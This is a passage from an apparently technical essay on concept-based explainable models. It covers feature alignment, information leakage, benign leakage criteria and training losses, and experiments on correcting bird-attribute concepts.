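Alignment also reduces the number of examples needed to match names to features. If ten yes-or-no concepts are mixed together in the features, Marconato and colleagues estimate that working out how the features correspond to the concepts could take up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 examples. With aligned features, changing each feature once is enough, for a total of ten changes.

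The requirement about order applies only to averages, so it allows a lot of noise. A feature that equals the size plus random noise with a standard deviation of 100 is aligned, because its average rises by 1 with each step in size, but its value is almost useless for estimating the size in any one image. The requirement also makes no sense for factors without an order, such as shape. For groups of factors, Marconato and colleagues instead require that the average features determine the factors and that a person can predict how the features respond. The second requirement depends on the person, so they suggest testing it in user studies.

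To measure alignment, they recommend IRS for the requirement about the other factors and a separate score for order. For each pair of settings of a factor, the tester computes the distance between the settings and the distance between the feature's averages at those settings. The order score is the rank correlation between these two lists of distances. However, this score can penalise aligned features. If a feature takes the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 for four sizes, the step from size 3 to size 4 moves it by 4, while the two steps from size 1 to size 3 move it by 3. The score is therefore about 0.77, even though the feature always rises with size. Correlating the ranks of the settings with the ranks of the averages would give 1 for any feature that always rises and −1 for any that always falls.

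### Names that the reader understands

An explanation can use aligned features and still fail because its reader doesn't know the concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of "intraepithelial", which a doctor may need and a patient won't understand. They therefore define alignment relative to a particular person's concepts. Labels from crowdworkers or public datasets can't guarantee alignment with a specific expert, who may use a familiar name in a different sense. Their earlier design, GlanceNet, aligns its features with the generative factors instead of the user's concepts, which they list as a weakness.

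By contrast, *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) counts a concept as meaningful only if different people associate similar meanings with it. "Intraepithelial" would meet this requirement among pathologists but not in the general population, so the result depends on whom the tester asks.

Alignment with the right person's concepts is still not enough for a good explanation. Marconato and colleagues point out that a reader may be inattentive, confused or given too much information at once. The model may also lack causal links that the reader takes for granted. For example, it might have aligned features for a piece of metal's temperature and colour but no connection between them. A reader who overwrites the temperature feature to see what would happen if the metal were hotter will find the colour unchanged, although heating the real metal would change its colour.

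Perfect alignment is not necessary either. People communicate well despite small differences in what they mean by a word. An explanation needs alignment only for the concepts and values that occur in it. For example, a model that judges whether apples are ripe needs a "colour" feature that identifies red correctly, even if that feature misidentifies blue.

### Criteria for the concepts and the weights

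*Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models* (2021) sets out wider criteria for explanation quality. A set of concepts is high-quality for a decision if the concepts together determine the true label, are approximately independent, have a meaning, and are easy to interpret. A set can meet one of these requirements and fail another. The quality of the weights is a separate criterion that applies only once the concepts are good.

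A leakage test covers little of this. It can show that the "shape" feature does not respond to size, which is one sense of independence. If independence instead meant a lack of correlation in natural data, the criterion would reject shape and position merely because the illustrators' habits correlate them. The test does not help decide whether a concept is simple or meaningful.

A good explanation can include a bad weight, just as a faithful explanation of BERT had to include its unusually strong response to service in restaurant reviews. Debugging a model therefore requires criteria for the model's reasoning as well as for the accuracy of the explanation.

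The requirement that the concepts determine the true label is the one that comes into conflict with freedom from leakage.

### When the concept set is incomplete

Suppose that a fair coin decides the position of each object in the two-factor example, and that the task is to recognise squares on the right. The explanation names only the shape. A model given the pure feature cannot distinguish squares on the right from squares on the left, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75%, whereas one given the leaky feature can also use the shading and reaches 90%.

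Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real applications are like this, and that some leakage is therefore necessary. The argument has five steps:

1. Real concept sets are usually incomplete, so the input X contains information about the label Y that the concepts C lack: I(Y; X | C) > 0.
2. A label predictor that receives only pure representations of the concepts cannot use this information.
3. Users find a loss of accuracy highly undesirable, even in exchange for a more interpretable model.
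4. A useful model must therefore let the missing information leak to the label predictor.
5. Developers can control this leakage so that users can still correct the model's concepts.

There is a strong case that concept sets are incomplete. Labelling many concepts for every training example is expensive, and developers can't know in advance which ones a future task will need. For example, a model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody included "scales" among its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that models whose concepts come from automatic methods still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. This is weaker evidence, because errors in predicting the concepts may also lower accuracy.

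The claim about users rests on studies in which people valued accuracy above interpretability. Those preferences may not hold everywhere. For example, a hospital might accept more errors from a model if its doctors could see every reason behind each output.

Whether the argument establishes leakage depends on how broadly we define the word. Espinosa Zarlenga counts as leakage any route by which information outside the concepts reaches the label predictor, including extra numbers not named after any concept. Under the narrower definition used so far, only a named feature can leak. A model for the squares task could keep S in the feature named "shape" and put P′ in a separate, unnamed number. It would reach the same 90%, and its "shape" feature would have an IRS of 1 and a Λ of 0. The argument therefore shows that the missing information must reach the label predictor, but not that a feature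 with a misleading name must carry it. With a linear label predictor, the explanation could list the unnamed number's contribution under "other information".

### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Each feature Mᵢ must split into a part Aᵢ that a user overwrites when correcting the concept, and a remainder Rᵢ. Let R stand for all the remainders, and let the subscript −i mean "all except i". The conditions are

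Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation: I(Y; Aᵢ | Rᵢ, M₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the remainders contain all the information about the label that the concepts lack. Localisation means that, given the rest of the features, the part a user can overwrite adds as much information about the label as the true concept adds given the other concepts. If a remainder held a second copy of the concept, the overwritable part would add nothing, and the user's corrections might not change the predicted label.

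In the squares task, the leaky feature splits into S and the remainder P′. The image contains no other information about the label, so sufficiency holds exactly. For localisation, the two sides are 0.36 and 0.31 bits when the coin sets the position. They are 0.59 and 0.76 bits in the illustrators' original images, because the shading in those images partly duplicates the shape's information about the label. The encoder is the same in both cases, so localisation depends on natural correlations, as do the measures from observational probing. The definition also doesn't limit how far apart the two sides may be.

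To obtain such features, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training objective. During training, the developer overwrites every concept with its true value and measures the task loss that remains:

L_int = E[ L(f(g(x) with all concepts set to c), y) ]

If L is the logarithmic loss and f is the best possible label predictor, this average equals

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The encoder can't affect H(Y | C), so it can lower L_int only by putting more of the information about Y that the concepts lack into the remainders. Minimising L_int therefore maximises I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires. The proof assumes that overwriting the concepts leaves the remainders intact.

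The loss doesn't guarantee localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga conjectures that localisation follows anyway, because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using a concept value that training supplies is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. One experiment supports this conjecture. In an ordinary network with no concept loss, training with L_int overwrote 22 neurons with the true values of 22 concepts. The neurons' own outputs came to predict those concepts with a mean AUC of about 81%.

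### Birds described by 22 attributes

The main test uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 attributes. The leaky model passes 22 concept features and 500 unnamed numbers to a linear label predictor. The comparison model passes only the concept features, and its label predictor was trained on the concepts' true values.

| | Leaky model trained with L_int | Model without unnamed numbers |
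|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Mean concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the inputs that matter most to the two label predictors, taking the five with the largest weights in each model for each species. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, close to the 4.45 shared by two comparison models trained from different random starting points. A leaky model trained without L_int shared only 2.01. After several corrections, the leaky model was also more accurate than the comparison model with every concept corrected. He asks why we should call one of these models interpretable and not the other.

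The overlap in weights is weaker evidence than it appears because it covers only the five largest weights and ignores the combined effect of the rest. If five concepts each had a weight of 2 and the 500 unnamed numbers each had a weight of 0.1, the concepts would top the list, but their weights would total 10, while those of the unnamed numbers would total 50. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the number it multiplies, and nothing limits the scale of the unnamed numbers.

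We also don't know that the comparison model is free of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga describes it as a baseline with minimal leakage, because its label predictor never learned from the encoder's outputs. But the encoder in the dSprites experiment also learned from concept labels alone, and its features still revealed the object's position.

The accuracy figures don't isolate the effect of missing concepts either. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) reports 47.9% accuracy with the same 22 attributes for a model that rounds its concept predictions to yes or no. A linear classifier given the true attributes reached 84.9%, so most of the model's errors seem to come from mispredicting the attributes rather than from the absence of the other 90. Leaving those out still lowers accuracy, since the same kind of model reached 69.6% with all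 112. With more attributes, the label predictor can better compensate for a mispredicted one.

A model that read the 22 attributes perfectly would therefore be more accurate than the leaky model, without any leakage. Such a model may be impossible in practice. All photographs of a species share the same labels in this dataset, so a photograph's labels can include attributes that the bird's posture hides. An encoder could get those right only by recognising the species from other clues.

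### What the bird test leaves out

None of these measurements involves changing a nuisance factor. Suppose the 500 unnamed numbers encode the background, and seabirds usually appear over water. The background information would raise the species accuracy without necessarily affecting the concept AUC or the five largest weights. The explanation would list a seabird's attributes but omit the water. Replacing the background while keeping the bird the same would change the output and reveal the omission.

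Espinosa Zarlenga deliberately sets aside such *shortcuts*, meaning correlations that help in the training data but not in general, along with the risk that corrections work badly when the data change. He considers these legitimate concerns, but ones that apply to neural networks as a whole. That is a reasonable way to divide up research, but an explanation still has to account for whatever the model actually uses to make its predictions. Sufficiency even favours shortcuts, because if the background helps to predict the species beyond everything else in the image, the remainders must encode it.

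He also replies to the complaint that users can't see the leaked information. He argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, so leaky models are no worse in this respect. He adds that a partial explanation is still useful.

The reply is right about the label but not about the output. In the squares task, the clean model gives a positive output for every square. "Because it is a square" fully explains that output, even when the square is on the left and the output is wrong. It doesn't explain why the correct label is positive, since the label also depends on position. The leaky model is right more often, but "because it is a square" only partly explains its output. A user who wants to understand birds may prefer the more accurate model, while someone auditing the model needs to know what the explanation omits.

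### Corrections that make predictions worse

Two October 2026 papers, both co-authored by Espinosa Zarlenga, examine what happens when users correct models that contain unnamed numbers. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that an accurate correction can do unlimited harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

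The proof uses a small example. The label is Y = C + bU, where the named concept C and the unnamed factor U are independent fair coins. Let b be 10, and let the model misread C in 1% of cases. Its unnamed number Z is 1 if U differs from the model's reading of C, and 0 if they match. The label predictor recovers U by comparing Z with the concept feature.

Suppose C and U are both 1 but the model reads C as 0. The reading differs from U, so Z is 1. The label predictor correctly infers that U is 1 and predicts 0 + 10 = 10, only 1 below the true label of 11. If a user then corrects the concept to 1, Z stays at 1, so the label predictor wrongly infers that U is 0 and predicts 1 + 0 = 1, which is off by 10. Over all cases, such corrections raise the average squared error from 0.01 to 1, although sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits. The harm grows without limit as b increases.

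Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that benign leakage alone doesn't guarantee useful corrections, because a label predictor can ignore the corrections. The new result is stronger, since the harm remains even when the label predictor is optimal for the uncorrected features. The example has only one concept, so the quantity that rises is the loss under full correction. Training with L_int would penalise that rise, so the example does not count against L_int.

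When there are many concepts, however, users rarely correct all of them, and L_int does not constrain the partly corrected states. Verghese and colleagues tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different sets of 50 attributes. For each set, they trained models with and without the extra losses and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Without either loss, correcting every attribute raised the average task loss by 0.0198. With L_int, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still included a partly corrected state that was worse than no correction.

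They therefore add a second loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

L_mono = E[ max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it) ]

Adding this loss reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4%, while species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The shares overstate the problem because they count every increase in loss, however small. On average, the worst state raised the loss by 0.0054 with L_int alone and by 0.0004 with both losses. Attribute sets that left more of the label unexplained were associated with more harm, so corrections are least reliable in the incomplete settings that benign leakage was meant for.

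### Unnamed numbers that respond to corrections

The harm in the example arises because Z stays the same when the concept changes. Marcou and colleagues let the unnamed numbers change too. For each image, their model predicts a joint Gaussian distribution over the concepts and the unnamed numbers, including how strongly they vary together. When a user corrects the concepts from their predicted values μ_c to z_c, the unnamed numbers' averages move from μ_r to

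μ_r + Σ_rc Σ_cc⁻¹ (z_c − μ_c)

Σ_cc contains the variances and covariances of the concepts, and Σ_rc contains the covariances between the unnamed numbers and the concepts. For example, if there is one concept with variance 1 and one unnamed number whose covariance with it is 0.5, raising the concept by 2 raises the unnamed number by 1.

With 22 attributes, this model recognised 68.2% of the birds before any correction and over 90% when users corrected every attribute. With 500 unnamed numbers and no L_int, corrections barely changed the accuracy, presumably because the label predictor relied on those numbers instead. Marcou and colleagues chose the concepts to correct at random and report average accuracy, so their results don't show how often a particular order of corrections does harm.

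Letting corrections spread also complicates the explanation. Suppose the score is the concept plus twice the unnamed number. Raising the concept by 2 also raises the unnamed number by 1, so the score rises by 4. A user would expect it to rise by only 2, because the explanation lists the concept with a weight of 1. An explanation of what corrections do would need to include this indirect effect.

Marcou and colleagues suggest that the covariances could help interpret the unnamed numbers, but they show covariances for only two images and leave closer study to future work. A covariance between an unnamed number and "has a hooked beak" would also not show whether the background affects that number.
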